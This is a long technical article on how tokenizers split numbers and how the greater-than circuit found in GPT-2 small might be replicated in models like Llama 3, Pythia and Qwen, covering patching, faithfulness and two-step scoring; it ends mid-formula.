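# Number Tokenization and the Replication of Greater-Than and Arithmetic Circuits in Language Models

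## How language models split numbers into tokens, and what a circuit is

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one token at a time. A token can be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a run of digits. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into tokens before it reaches the network and replaces each one with its number in a fixed list, the vocabulary. The network turns each token into a vector and outputs the probability that each entry in the vocabulary comes next. Models differ in how their tokenizers split numbers. For example, 42 is one token in GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, but two tokens, 4 and 2, in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5.

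The difference matters for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behavior by the computations inside it. The best-known explanation of how a language model compares two numbers is the greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small, which researchers found using prompts about years whose last two digits form a single token. The best-known accounts of addition also come mostly from models that write a short answer as one token. There is less evidence from models that handle one digit at a time, and a finding about one kind of model may not hold for the other.

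### How tokenizers treat digits

Most tokenizers are built with byte-pair encoding (BPE), which runs once, before the model is trained. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) describes the steps. The vocabulary starts with single characters (strictly, bytes). BPE finds the two neighboring entries that occur together most often in a large body of text, adds the pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and merges it everywhere in the text. It repeats these steps until the vocabulary reaches a set size. If 1 and 9 often appear side by side, 19 becomes a token, and a later merge may join 19 and 45 into 1945. The tokenizer then splits new text by applying the same merges in the same order.

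This procedure does not take place value into account. Numbers get their own token if they are frequent enough in the training text. In GPT-2, those are small numbers, the years from 1930 to 2020 and round values such as 10000, according to *Right to Left Integer Tokenization* (2024). In *bpe blues +*, the blogger nostalgebraist checked how GPT-2 tokenizes every number up to 9999 with a space in front. Every one-digit and two-digit number is one token, and the first number that GPT-2 splits is 362. Of the three-digit numbers, 45% are one token and 55% are two, while 95.7% of four-digit numbers are two. The position of the split also varies. In an example from *Integer tokenization is now much less insane* (2024), 2249 becomes 2 and 249, 2250 becomes 22 and 50, and 2251 becomes 225 and 1.

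Later tokenizers apply a fixed rule for splitting digits before they use the statistics. A single-digit tokenizer gives every digit its own token, so ten tokens suffice for all numbers. Singh and Strouse list Meta's Llama 1 and 2, Mistral and Google's PaLM as working this way. The tokenizer of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 instead has a token for every string of one, two or three digits and splits longer numbers into groups of three from the left. Both this tokenizer and GPT-2's purely statistical one count as multi-digit tokenizers.

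Meta changed how Llama models split numbers between versions. Llama 3 takes up to three digits at a time from the left, so 1732 becomes 173 and 2. *Tokenization and the Arithmetic Cliff*, a personal project page, makes the common error of treating all Llama models alike, listing Llama 1, 2 and 3 together as digit-by-digit. Hugging Face's *From Digits to Decisions* prints Llama 3's splitting pattern, which contains the expression `\p{N}{1,3}`, meaning one to three numerals at a time. The same expression appears in *llama-3.2-from-scratch / tokenizer.py*, a script that loads the Llama 3 vocabulary. Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, recorded the tokens of several models for numbers between 4 and 20 and found that 10, 11 and 12 are each one token in Llama 3.

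Accounts of Pythia also conflict. Pythia is a family of research models from the non-profit EleutherAI that interpretability researchers use widely. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Behavior for Large Language Models regarding Numeral Systems*, group it with Llama 3 and GPT-4o as a model that splits numbers into regular groups of three digits. *Tokenization and the Arithmetic Cliff* reports irregular pieces, with 12345 as a single token, 5506 split into 5 and 506, and 42098 split into 420 and 98. The second account is almost certainly right. Pythia uses the tokenizer of GPT-NeoX, an earlier EleutherAI model. OpenBioML, a research project that builds on these models, describes that tokenizer as a BPE tokenizer newly trained on the Pile, a large text collection. The maker of a modified version, *gpt neox tokenizer digits*, deleted every token with two digits in a row and gives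 2013 as an example. A tokenizer limited to three digits per token would not have contained 2013.

The table shows how seven tokenizers split four numbers. A dot marks a boundary between tokens, and an underscore stands for a token that holds only the space before the number.

| Tokenizer | 42 | 147 | 1732 | 12345 | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 42 | 147 | 17 · 32 | 123 · 45 | *bpe blues +*; *Tokenization and the Arithmetic Cliff* for 12345 |
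| Pythia | 42 (probable) | 147 (probable) | irregular | 12345 | *Tokenization and the Arithmetic Cliff* |
| Llama 2 | 4 · 2 | 1 · 4 · 7 | 1 · 7 · 3 · 2 | 1 · 2 · 3 · 4 · 5 | Singh and Strouse; Hugging Face |
| Llama 3 | 42 | 147 | 173 · 2 | 123 · 45 | Hugging Face; Cacioli |
| Mistral 7B | _ · 4 · 2 | _ · 1 · 4 · 7 | _ · 1 · 7 · 3 · 2 | _ · 1 · 2 · 3 · 4 · 5 | Cacioli |
| Gemma 2 | 4 · 2 | 1 · 4 · 7 | 1 · 7 · 3 · 2 | 1 · 2 · 3 · 4 · 5 | Cacioli; Zhou and colleagues |
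| Qwen 2.5 | 4 · 2 | 1 · 4 · 7 | 1 · 7 · 3 · 2 | 1 · 2 · 3 · 4 · 5 | Cacioli; Zhou and colleagues |

For the single-digit models and Llama 3, the tokenization rule determines every cell, even for numbers whose tokens no one has printed. GPT-2 and Pythia have no such rule. The original greater-than task depends on GPT-2 splitting 1732 into 17 and 32, which is consistent with the finding in *bpe blues +* that no four-digit number below 4761 needs three tokens. For Pythia, 13 and 859 are single tokens in the examples on the project page, so 42 and 147 probably are too. Those examples don't show how Pythia splits 1732, so anyone running a year-based task on it should print the tokens first.

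Other open model families also differ in how they split numbers. *Integer tokenization is now much less insane* places DeepSeek and Yi among the single-digit models, and Hugging Face confirms this for DeepSeek-V2. In Cacioli's measurements, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini behaves like Mistral, with the extra token for the space. Zhou and colleagues put InternLM in the three-digit group, and Singh and Strouse list OLMo, from early 2024, as plain BPE. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, and a family name doesn't reliably indicate how a later version splits numbers, since the method changed between Llama 2 and Llama 3.

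Whatever the tokenizer, a token's ID in the vocabulary doesn't indicate the value of the number it represents. In Llama 3, the tokens for 10, 11 and 12 have IDs 605, 806 and 717. The model has to learn from text alone that 11 comes between 10 and 12, and it has to learn the order of a thousand such tokens, compared with ten for a model that splits numbers into single digits.

### What changes for a study of circuits

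In a language model of this type, the vector at each position can take in information only from its own token and earlier ones. In GPT-2, 42 is a single token, so any component that reads its position can get the complete number. In Qwen 2.5, the vector at the first digit, 4, is the same whether the number is 4, 42 or 4200, so nothing at that position can represent the number's value. The model can represent the complete number only at the last digit or later, once it has combined the digits.

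Llama 3 has a version of this problem too. It groups digits from the left, so a token's place value depends on how many digits follow it. The token 173 stands for 173 in the number 173, for 1730 in 1732 and for 17300 in 17325.

The number of positions also affects the most common kind of experiment, in which a researcher runs a model on two prompts and swaps internal activity between matching positions. Replacing 9 with 10, or 99 with 100, leaves the length of a prompt unchanged in Llama 3 but adds a token in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral. Studies of models that split numbers into single digits therefore have to compare numbers with equal digit counts or align the prompts some other way.

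Token counts don't explain every difference between models. Cacioli measured how far apart six models place neighboring numbers internally and found that all six had a larger gap between 9 and 10 than a logarithmic number scale predicts. Two of the six were versions of Llama 3, which encodes both numbers as single tokens. Cacioli attributes the gap to the change in the number's length and written form. Llama 3 receives token IDs rather than characters, so its gap probably reflects how its training text uses one-digit and two-digit numbers.

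Tokenization also sets the number of steps in an answer, because a model writes one token at a time and computes again with each new token added to its input. The sum 180 takes one step in GPT-2 and Llama 3 and three in Gemma 2 or Qwen 2.5. For nine-digit addition, *Integer tokenization is now much less insane* counts nine or ten steps with single digits and three or four with groups of three. A researcher can read a one-token answer from a single set of output probabilities, but a three-token answer has three sets, and each could come from a different mechanism. Researchers therefore have to specify which step they are explaining, since a circuit for the first digit may not explain the last.

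People who add on paper start with the units and carry to the left, but models write the most significant digit first. This matters because a change in the last digit of an input can change the first digit of the answer: 147 + 352 is 499, while 147 + 353 is 500. A model that gives each digit its own token has to resolve the entire chain of carries, at least implicitly, before its first output token, or else guess. Llama 3 writes 499 or 500 as one token, so the order of digits within it plays no role.

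With longer numbers, Llama 3 has to write the answer from left to right in groups of digits, and these groups may not line up with those in the addends. Hugging Face gives the example 3789 + 8791 = 12580. Llama 3 reads the addends as 378 · 9 and 879 · 1 and writes the answer as 125 · 80. The first token of each addend covers thousands, hundreds and tens, while the first token of the answer covers ten-thousands, thousands and hundreds. To produce that first answer token, the model has to combine information across group boundaries, even before accounting for any carry.

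### The parts of a model and the tools for studying them

GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and the other models here are all transformers. A transformer keeps a vector at each token position, called the residual stream. It starts as the token's own vector, and each layer in turn reads it and adds something to it. A layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Attention heads copy information from earlier positions to the current one, and they are the only way the 4 in 4 · 2 can influence the vector at the 2. The MLP transforms the vector at each position separately, using many simple units called neurons. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

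Each component adds its output to a shared stream, so later components receive the sum of what earlier ones wrote. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) represents the model as a graph whose nodes are the input, the attention heads, the MLPs and the output. An edge runs from each node to every later node, which it can in principle affect.

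Researchers studying how language models handle numbers often analyze this graph with probes and activation patching. A probe is a simple classifier or regression trained on a model's internal vectors to read out some quantity, such as the tens digit or whether a number is at least 10. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the vector, but not that the model uses it. Activation patching tests this directly. The researcher replaces a component's activity on one prompt with its activity on another and checks whether the output changes.

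Cacioli's study illustrates the difference between what a probe can find and what the model uses. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, a probe found a direction in the vectors that separates numbers below 10 from the rest. Cacioli then pushed the vectors along this direction while the model judged which of two numbers was larger. At layers 5 and 8, this changed the model's confidence 44 to 70 times as much as pushes in random directions did. At layers 16 to 27, where the two groups of numbers were most clearly separated, it had almost no effect. This is one experiment on one model by a single researcher, but it is a good reason not to infer a mechanism from a probe alone.

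Patching has an advantage over the older practice of setting a component to zero. Activity inside a model is seldom exactly zero, as Hanna and colleagues point out, so a zero may break the model simply because it is abnormal. Patching instead uses activity from a second prompt, so the values stay within the normal range. This corrupted prompt resembles the original but calls for a different answer. For the greater-than task, the original prompt might be "The war lasted from the year 1842 to the year 18", with sensible continuations from 43 to 99. The corrupted version replaces 42 with 01. The score is the total probability of the two-digit continuations above 42 minus the total probability of those at or below it, so it lies between −1 and 1.

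### Circuits and faithfulness

A circuit is a small part of the graph that suffices for the model's behavior on one task. Hanna and colleagues define it as the minimal such subgraph and say that circuits generally take up no more than 5% of a model. To test a proposed circuit, researchers corrupt everything outside it and check whether the model still does the task. Patching a single attention head can't show that a circuit is sufficient. If patching ruins the answer, the head is necessary, but dozens of others may be necessary as well.

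To find candidates, one could corrupt each edge separately and measure how far the score falls. A large model has too many edges for that. Hanna and colleagues use an approximation that multiplies the change in a component's output between the two prompts by the slope of the score with respect to the input of the component that receives it:

estimated effect of edge (u, v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇m

Here zᵤ is the output of component u on the original prompt, z′ᵤ is its output on the corrupted prompt, and ∇m is the slope of the score m at the input of component v. Two forward runs and one backward run give estimates for all edges. Because the slope at a single point can be misleading, they compute it at several points between the two prompts. They then rank the edges by the absolute size of the estimated effect and keep as many of the top edges as they need.

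How many they need depends on faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that survives when every edge outside the circuit carries activity from the corrupted prompt. The formula is

F = (m_C − m_0) / (m − m_0)

where m is the score of the whole model on the original prompts, m_C the score with only the circuit intact, and m_0 the score on the corrupted prompts.

As an invented example, suppose a model scores 0.80 on the greater-than task and −0.40 on the corrupted prompts, where most of the probability moves to years just after 01. With the circuit intact and everything else corrupted, it scores 0.62. Then F = (0.62 + 0.40) / (0.80 + 0.40) = 1.02 / 1.20 = 0.85, so the circuit recovers 85% of the difference between the corrupted and normal scores. Because the formula subtracts the corrupted score m_0, a circuit that contributes nothing gets F = 0 even when m_0 is far from zero.

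A value below 1 means that the circuit lacks some edges that help with the task. F can also exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out edges that work against the right answer. For example, F would be 1.10 if m_C were 0.92. In practice, researchers stop short of 1 because the last few percent require many minor edges. Hanna and colleagues take the smallest circuit that reaches 0.85. Averaged over five models, this circuit contained 0.71% of all edges for subject-verb agreement and 3.00% for a question about the colors of objects on a table.

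A faithfulness value is specific to one model, one set of prompts and one score, and tokenization affects all three. Replacing 42 with 01 changes one token in GPT-2 and two in Qwen 2.5. In Llama 3, it changes 184 · 2 to 180 · 1. The century and the tens digit share a token there, so a prompt that ends after 18 splits digits that the model usually groups together. If a model cannot do the task in the form given, m is close to m_0, the denominator approaches zero, and F becomes meaningless. Equal values of F in two models indicate that the circuits are equally complete, but do not show whether they compute the answer in the same way.

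## The greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP. After the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", it gives most of its probability to two-digit numbers above 32. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) traced this behavior to seven attention heads and four MLPs. The heads copy the start year to the end of the prompt, and the MLPs raise the probability of later years.

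### The task and its two scores

The prompts all follow one template, which takes one of 120 nouns for things that can last, such as "war", "pilgrimage" and "coma". The first two digits of the year range from 11 to 17 and the last two from 02 to 98.

GPT-2 reads common years, including 1700, as one token, so Hanna and colleagues left out all such years. After a prompt that ends in 17, the token 00 would complete the year 1700, but the token sequence 17 · 00 never occurred in GPT-2's training. They also left out the lowest and highest remaining start years in each century, so that every prompt has at least one right and one wrong answer.

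They used two scores: the probability difference, already described for this task, and cutoff sharpness. With YY for the start year's last two digits and p for the probability of a two-digit token,

cutoff sharpness = p at YY + 1, minus p at YY − 1

Cutoff sharpness guards against a trivial solution. A model that always answered 99 would get a perfect probability difference without using the start year, but its cutoff sharpness would be close to zero.

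Across 10,000 prompts, GPT-2 small reached a probability difference of 81.7% and a cutoff sharpness of 6.0%. The 6.0% is better than it looks, because the probability is spread over many valid years, so each gets little. The model's most likely continuation was valid for every prompt. Probabilities fell off 15 to 20 years after the start year, which probably reflects how long wars and dynasties last in the training text.

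### Finding the circuit

To find the components responsible, Hanna and colleagues used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes a component's activity only along a chosen path instead of for every later component. For example, the output can receive MLP 10's activity from the corrupted prompt while layer 11 still receives MLP 10's normal activity. Any fall in the score is then due to MLP 10's direct effect on the output.

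The corrupted prompts have a start year ending in 01. A component that normally raises the probability of years after 32 will therefore raise the probability of years after 01, including 02 to 32, which are wrong for the original prompt. This makes the error large and easy to measure.

The researchers searched backward from the output, first patching the direct path to it from each of the 144 heads and 12 MLPs, one at a time. MLPs 8 to 11 and head 9.1 (layer 9, head 1, counting both from zero) had the largest effects. But an MLP works on only one position, so attention heads had to bring the start year to the end of the prompt. To find them, the researchers repeated the search for components that act through each of the four MLPs. MLP 11 relied mostly on the three MLPs before it, MLP 10 on MLPs 8 and 9, and MLP 9 on MLP 8 and head 9.1. MLP 8 relied on six heads in layers 5 to 8.

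### From the start year to the answer

The circuit begins at the token for the start year's last two digits. MLPs 0 to 3 and heads 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 process the vector there, which starts as the token's embedding.

Heads 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8, 8.11 and 9.1 then copy the result to the last position of the prompt. (Two figure captions in the paper list 7.11 and 8.10 instead of 7.10 and 8.11. The text is probably right, since an appendix describes 7.11 as a head outside the circuit.) At the last position, these heads attend to the start year's last two digits. The researchers examined the heads' output with the logit lens, which multiplies a component's output by the matrix that converts the model's final vector into token scores. For the start year 1732, the token 32 got the highest score in the vocabulary, so the heads in effect add the number 32 to the residual stream at the last position.

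The MLPs at that position turn "32" into "above 32". For each MLP, the table gives its logit lens pattern and the drop in performance when the researchers patched its direct path to the output or its indirect paths through later MLPs.

| MLP | What its output favors | Drop, direct path | Drop, indirect paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Mostly the start year itself | 14% | 39% |
| 9 | Years above the start year | 28% | 32% |
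| 10 | Years above the start year | 56% | 16% |
| 11 | Roughly the first 50 years after it | not given | none possible |

MLP 8 mainly prepares the input for MLPs 9 to 11, which do the comparison in steps. MLP 11 also limits how long the event can last.

To test the circuit as a whole, Hanna and colleagues gave the model corrupted input everywhere except along the circuit's paths. The probability difference was 72.7%, or 89% of the normal score (the paper gives 89.5%), and cutoff sharpness rose to 8%. When they instead corrupted the input inside the circuit and kept it normal elsewhere, the probability difference fell to −36.6%, meaning the model gave wrong years more probability than correct ones. These figures cover only the seven heads and the late MLPs. A version that includes the early components reached 71.5%. That version kept normal input in the heads' queries, which help determine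 where a head attends, so it only partly explains how the heads find the start year.

The 89% is a ratio of two scores. It doesn't correct for the corrupted score, as the faithfulness formula does, so it isn't equivalent to F = 0.89.

### How the MLPs make the comparison

A neuron always adds the same pattern of token scores, scaled up or down by its activation. Greater-than needs a different pattern for each start year because the cutoff moves, so no single neuron can compute it. MLP 10 has 3,072 neurons, and Hanna and colleagues could corrupt most of them with almost no effect. The fourth most important neuron always raises the scores of late years. The tenth lowers the scores of all years, but only when the start year is in roughly the last ten of the century and few valid answers remain. The ten most important neurons together produce a rough cutoff, and the top 100 or 200 produce a much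 sharper one.

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) gives a simpler description of MLP 10. A transcoder is a network that learns to reproduce an MLP's output from its input, using units called features, few of which are active at once. The most important features in MLP 10 each respond to start years in a certain range and raise the model's scores for the years that follow. They get the start year through head 9.1, as in the 2023 account. A handful of features recovered most of the model's performance, while doing the same with neurons took many more. However, the transcoder doesn't reproduce the MLP exactly. One of its features raised the scores for all years about equally, and performance dropped sharply when the researchers included it.

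It is less clear whether the model uses the order of the numbers to compare them. Hanna and colleagues projected the vectors entering the late MLPs onto two dimensions and found the start years arranged in order around a curve. The vectors for the two-digit tokens already have much of this order before the first layer, though 02 to 09 lie apart from the rest. But removing the two dimensions barely changed performance, and removing all the start-year information that a linear method could find in the heads' output lowered the probability difference only from 81.7% to 64.7%.

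### Where else the circuit is active

Hanna and colleagues then tried other prompts that end in the first two digits of a number. The last column gives the share of performance that remained when they corrupted everything outside the original year circuit.

| Prompt | Right answer | GPT-2's answer | Year circuit's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The (noun) started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17 | larger | larger | 98.8% |
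| The price of that (luxury good) ranges from $ 17YY to $ 17 | larger | larger | 88.9% |
| 1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 17YY, 17 | larger | larger | 67.8% |
| The (noun) ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17 | smaller | larger | over 90% |
| The (noun) lasted from the year 7YY BC to the year 7 | smaller | larger | over 90% |
| 17YY is smaller than 17 | larger | YY itself | uses other components |
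| 1799, 1753, 1733, 1701, 16YY, 16 | smaller | spread around YY | uses other components |

In the first three rows, the model reuses the circuit correctly. Of these, the price prompt matters most because it has nothing to do with dates. For the number sequence, the model also used MLP 7 and two more heads, and adding them to the circuit brought the share to 90.3%.

The fourth and fifth rows show the most informative failures. An event that ended in 1732 must have started earlier, yet GPT-2 uses the same circuit to predict a later year. In these cases, corrupting parts of the circuit improves the answers. For the prompt "17YY is smaller than 17", the correct answer is a larger number, but the model doesn't use the circuit and repeats YY. The circuit's activity evidently depends much more on whether the prompt resembles a range or a rising sequence than on what the sentence means.

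GPT-2 also uses this circuit when it continues a short random sequence of years, mostly producing a number larger than the last one. This tendency weakens as the sequence grows and disappears at 20 numbers.

Hanna and colleagues place the mechanism between memorization and general arithmetic. They argue against a general ability because the model fails on "less than" and "equal to" and the evidence that it uses the order of the numbers is weak. The MLPs could instead be a lookup table that stores which two-digit tokens come later than each start year. But the same mechanism also works for prices, so it is more than a memory of particular sentences about wars.

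At least one head in the circuit, 9.1, is also involved when GPT-2 small continues lists of numerals. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) found that this head attends strongly only to the last item in the list and scores high on a test of whether it promotes the next number. Promoting the next number fits the greater-than task, where that number is always a valid answer, and may help explain why rising sequences activate the circuit.

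### How well the circuit has held up

The circuit became a standard test case for methods that find circuits automatically. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) applied three strict tests to it. The first checks whether the circuit and the full model are equally likely to outperform each other on a prompt. The second checks whether the rest of the model retains any information about performance on the task, and the third checks whether every edge is needed. The circuit failed all three, and removing about half of its edges did not reduce its faithfulness. However, the circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model, so its performance isn't due to chance.

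High performance doesn't identify a single correct circuit. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026), a reference circuit for greater-than was 99.67% accurate, and circuits of the same size from three automatic methods averaged between 98.69% and 99.79%. The heads and MLPs in the 2023 paper are therefore best read as one good description of the mechanism, with some unnecessary connections.

*What Survives Distillation?* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) tested DistilGPT-2, a six-layer model trained to imitate GPT-2, on the greater-than task. DistilGPT-2 reached 87.3% accuracy, compared with 94.0% for GPT-2. It has no layer 9, but its head 4.1 attends to prompts in almost the same way as GPT-2's head 9.1, with a mean correlation of 0.945. This suggests that the copying step can move to an earlier layer. The paper's list of circuit heads also includes head 1.5, which Hanna and colleagues (2023)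 don't name. The paper didn't test the full chain from start year to answer, so it doesn't yet show that the whole circuit survives distillation.

### Goodfire's replication with cross-layer transcoders

*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, re-examines GPT-2 small using cross-layer transcoders. In these, unlike in ordinary transcoders, a feature can contribute to the reconstructed output of the MLP in its own layer and in every later layer. Goodfire trained 49,152 features for each of the 12 layers on 100 million tokens of web text.

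Goodfire then built an attribution graph, a map of how much each active feature contributes to other features and to the output. The graph covers one prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". For each of the ten most likely answers, Goodfire took the 16 features with the largest contributions. It then varied the start year to see which answers each feature promotes, and described a hand-picked selection of the features.

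Some of the most influential features promote larger numbers. One in layer 8 lowers answers up to about 12 and strongly raises those above 60, almost regardless of the start year, so it would still promote 62 for a start year of 90. Another promotes answers above about 15 and is also active before large prices and percentages. Other features contribute only for a few start years. One is limited to start years between 6 and 14, where it raises answers from about 10 to 30 and lowers larger ones. Another contributes only when the start year ends in 11.

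Goodfire also found features that seem out of place in a comparison. One promotes even answers after odd start years, and in ordinary text it activates before the second half of contrasting pairs such as "pros and cons". Another promotes multiples of 5. A third promotes small numbers after small start years, which works against the right answer, although it ranked 14th of 137 features by influence.

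In both accounts, information flows from the start year to late layers at the last position, and many partial contributions add up to a preference for later years. The accounts differ on how individual components respond to the start year. In the 2023 account, the important neurons respond to broad ranges of start years, and their sum follows the cutoff. Many of Goodfire's features either do not respond to the start year or respond to only a few values, more like entries in a lookup table.

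The method may cause part of this difference. In a joint review by researchers at Anthropic, Goodfire, Google DeepMind and other groups, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues attribute the narrow features to transcoder training, which rewards having few features active at once. They report that transcoders can split a smooth arrangement of numbers into separate cases. Each attribution graph also describes only one prompt, so the features chosen for 1711 may not be the ones that matter for 1780. Some features activate on start years in the test prompts that don't match the texts that activate them most, and Goodfire couldn't explain the mismatch. The replication therefore supports the overall route through the model but doesn't show whether GPT-2 itself works with broad ranges or narrow cases.

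### What the circuit owes to two-digit tokens

In every step of this mechanism, the start year's last two digits are a single token, and the answer is one of about a hundred tokens. The table lists the steps in order, using 1732 as the start year. The right-hand column is inferred from how single-digit tokenizers and transformers work, not from experiments.

| Step in GPT-2 small | Could it exist unchanged in a single-digit model? |
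|---|---|
| One token vector stands for 32 from the start | No. The input has separate vectors for 3 and 2. |
| Early layers process 32 at its own position | No. They would first have to bring the 3 to the position of the 2. |
| Heads at the last position attend to one position to get the start year | Only if the model has already combined the digits there. Otherwise heads must fetch tens and units from two positions. |
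| The heads' output points to the token 32 | No. The vocabulary has no such token. |
| MLPs raise every valid answer in one step | No. The model writes the tens digit first and the units digit in a second step. |
| Many neurons with fixed patterns add up to a cutoff | Yes, within one step, but the patterns would cover ten digit tokens. |

The property in the fourth row affects the research tools as well as the model. A model that tokenizes numbers digit by digit could still have an internal direction that represents 32, but the logit lens couldn't display it as a single token. A researcher would need a probe to find it and patching to show that the model uses it.

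Single-digit tokenization changes the output most. GPT-2 predicts both digits as one token, so after 1732 the cutoff falls between the neighboring tokens 32 and 33, and 33 to 99 are valid. A single-digit model predicts the tens digit first. After 1732, the digits 4 to 9 are valid, and 3 is valid only if the next digit is 3 or more. After 1739, 3 is never valid, so the first output digit depends on both digits of the start year. The units digit then depends on the tens digit the model has just written. If it wrote 3 after 1732, the units digit must be above 2, and if it wrote 4, any digit is valid. GPT-2's circuit has no equivalent of this second step.

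Computing the probability difference also takes two steps. The probability of 45 is the probability of 4 multiplied by the probability of 5 given 4. Scoring all the answers takes one run for the tens digit and ten more for the units. Hanna and colleagues advise choosing tasks that need only one run, because path patching examines one set of output probabilities at a time. A researcher could follow that advice by scoring only the tens digit, but would then be studying only part of the comparison.

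The 01 corruption carries over more easily. It keeps the prompt the same length and changes two tokens instead of one, which still meets the paper's advice that paired prompts differ by only one or two tokens. But patching both digits at once can't show which of them a component uses, so the researcher would also need prompts that change only the tens or only the units. Selecting years becomes simpler because 1700 and 1950 split into four digits like any other year and don't need to be excluded.

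## Rewriting the greater-than task for other tokenizers

The original greater-than prompts don't work on Llama 3. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) reports an accuracy of 100% for GPT-2 small and 0.0% for Llama 3 8B, and attributes the failure to the tokenizer. Llama 3's tokenizer splits 1645 into 164 and 5, but the prompt stops after the century, on the token 16. The model has presumably never seen a two-digit token followed directly by another, so it outputs whitespace and gives the correct years a low probability.

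Llama 3's splitting rule supports this explanation, because it allows a two-digit token only at the end of a number. For Llama 3, the second year in "The war lasted from the year 1645 to the year 16" is therefore already complete, and whitespace is a reasonable continuation. The 0.0% doesn't show that the model is unable to compare years. Haklay and colleagues left Llama 3 out of their greater-than experiments and studied it only on two tasks without numbers.

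Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 can continue the prompt normally, because it ends in the tokens 1 · 6, which also begin the year 1645. Only the score has to change for these models, because they produce the answer in two steps.

### Pythia and the original prompts

The task needed no such changes for Pythia. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) made 200 prompts with the original study's generator and kept the 01 corruption and the probability difference.

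This score makes sense only for years that Pythia splits after the century, as GPT-2 does. Pythia's splits are irregular, so some years may not fit, but the models learned the task well, which suggests that most of the prompts had the right form. If Pythia usually split 1732 into 173 and 2, it would probably have the same trouble as Llama 3 after a prompt ending in 17.

Tigges and colleagues used Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, each saved at 154 points during training on 300 billion tokens. All but the smallest model performed about equally well by the end of training. Above 160 million parameters, larger models did not learn greater-than any faster.

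For the models up to 2.8 billion parameters, Tigges and colleagues also searched for a circuit at every saved point, with a threshold of 80% of the model's performance. They followed two kinds of attention head that support the greater-than task:

- An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and promotes the token that came after it. In 17 · 32 … 17, it promotes 32, which brings the start year to the end of the prompt.
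- A successor head promotes the next item in a sequence, such as 12 after 11.

In most models, induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion training tokens, and the greater-than ability followed immediately. Successor heads emerged around the same time. Their characteristic behavior later weakened, but performance on the task did not. Tigges and colleagues suggest that fewer heads may have been performing this function, each with a larger effect.

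The timing is consistent with the idea that these heads make the task possible, but it is only a correlation, and it concerns the copying of the start year more than the comparison itself. In GPT-2 small, the late MLPs perform the comparison by turning "32" into "above 32". Tigges and colleagues did not follow them over training because the general behavior of MLPs is poorly understood. Their results are good evidence that GPT-2's types of attention head recur in another family with multi-digit tokens, but weaker evidence that this family makes the comparison in the same way.

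Copying under other tokenizers could also work through induction heads, although this is a prediction, not an experimental result. Llama 3 splits the start year 1732 into 173 · 2, so a prompt ending in 17 has no earlier 17 to match. In a single-digit model, the final 1 · 7 would match the start of 1 · 7 · 3 · 2, and induction would promote 3, the tens digit. If the model then wrote 3, the match would grow to 1 · 7 · 3, and induction would promote 2, the units digit. Induction would thus supply the start year's units digit exactly when the model needs it to choose the final digit. With a start year of 1739, however, the model needs the 9 one step earlier, because no valid ending begins with 3, and induction alone would not provide it then.

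### Scoring an answer that takes two steps

If the start year ends in 42, there are 57 valid endings, from 43 to 99. Of these, 50 begin with a digit from 5 to 9, and the other seven begin with 4. But the invalid endings 40, 41 and 42 also begin with 4.

The exact score therefore has two parts:

P(valid) = P(first digit above 4) + P(4) × P(second digit above 2, given 4)

The probability of an invalid ending has the same form:

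P(invalid) = P(first digit below 4) + P(4) × P(second digit 2 or below, given 4)

The probability difference is the first minus the second, as in GPT-2. For other start years, the tens digit replaces 4 and the units digit replaces 2.

Suppose a model assigns a total probability of 0.55 to the digits 5 to 9, 0.35 to 4, and 0.05 to the digits 0 to 3. The remaining 0.05 goes to tokens that aren't digits. After 4, the model assigns 0.90 to the digits 3 to 9 and 0.10 to the digits 0 to 2. Then P(valid) is 0.55 + 0.35 × 0.90 = 0.865, and P(invalid) is 0.05 + 0.35 × 0.10 = 0.085, so the probability difference is 0.78. More than a third of P(valid) comes from endings that begin with 4, even though these are only seven of the 57 valid endings.

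Such a large share is plausible because, in GPT-2 small, the probability falls off 15 to 20 years after the start year. The years just above the cutoff therefore matter out of proportion to their number. They also test the comparison most precisely.

The two-step score takes only one run of the model, with a 4 added to the end of the prompt. Later tokens can't affect earlier positions, so the output at the 8 in 1 · 8 · 4 still gives the probabilities for the tens digit, and the output at the final 4 gives those for the units digit. Scoring every ending would take ten extra runs, which are unnecessary because validity depends on the units digit only after a 4.

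Cutoff sharpness, the original study's second score, can also be computed with single-digit tokens. For the start year 1842, it is P(43) − P(41), which equals P(4) × [P(3, given 4) − P(1, given 4)]. If the start year ends in 0 or 9, the two neighboring years have different tens digits, so the researcher needs the units probabilities after each of them.

The formula still assumes that another digit follows the first. It counts every first digit above 4 as valid, but a model that writes 5 and then a space has produced the year 185. If this happens often, the researcher should multiply the probability of each first digit by the probability that another digit follows.

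A shortcut can distort the score. Code written for GPT-2 looks up one token for each ending from 00 to 99. With a single-digit tokenizer, a careless version might use only the first digit of each ending and count it once per ending. For a start year ending in 42, this gives

10 × P(5 to 9) + 7 × P(4) − 10 × P(0 to 3) − 3 × P(4)

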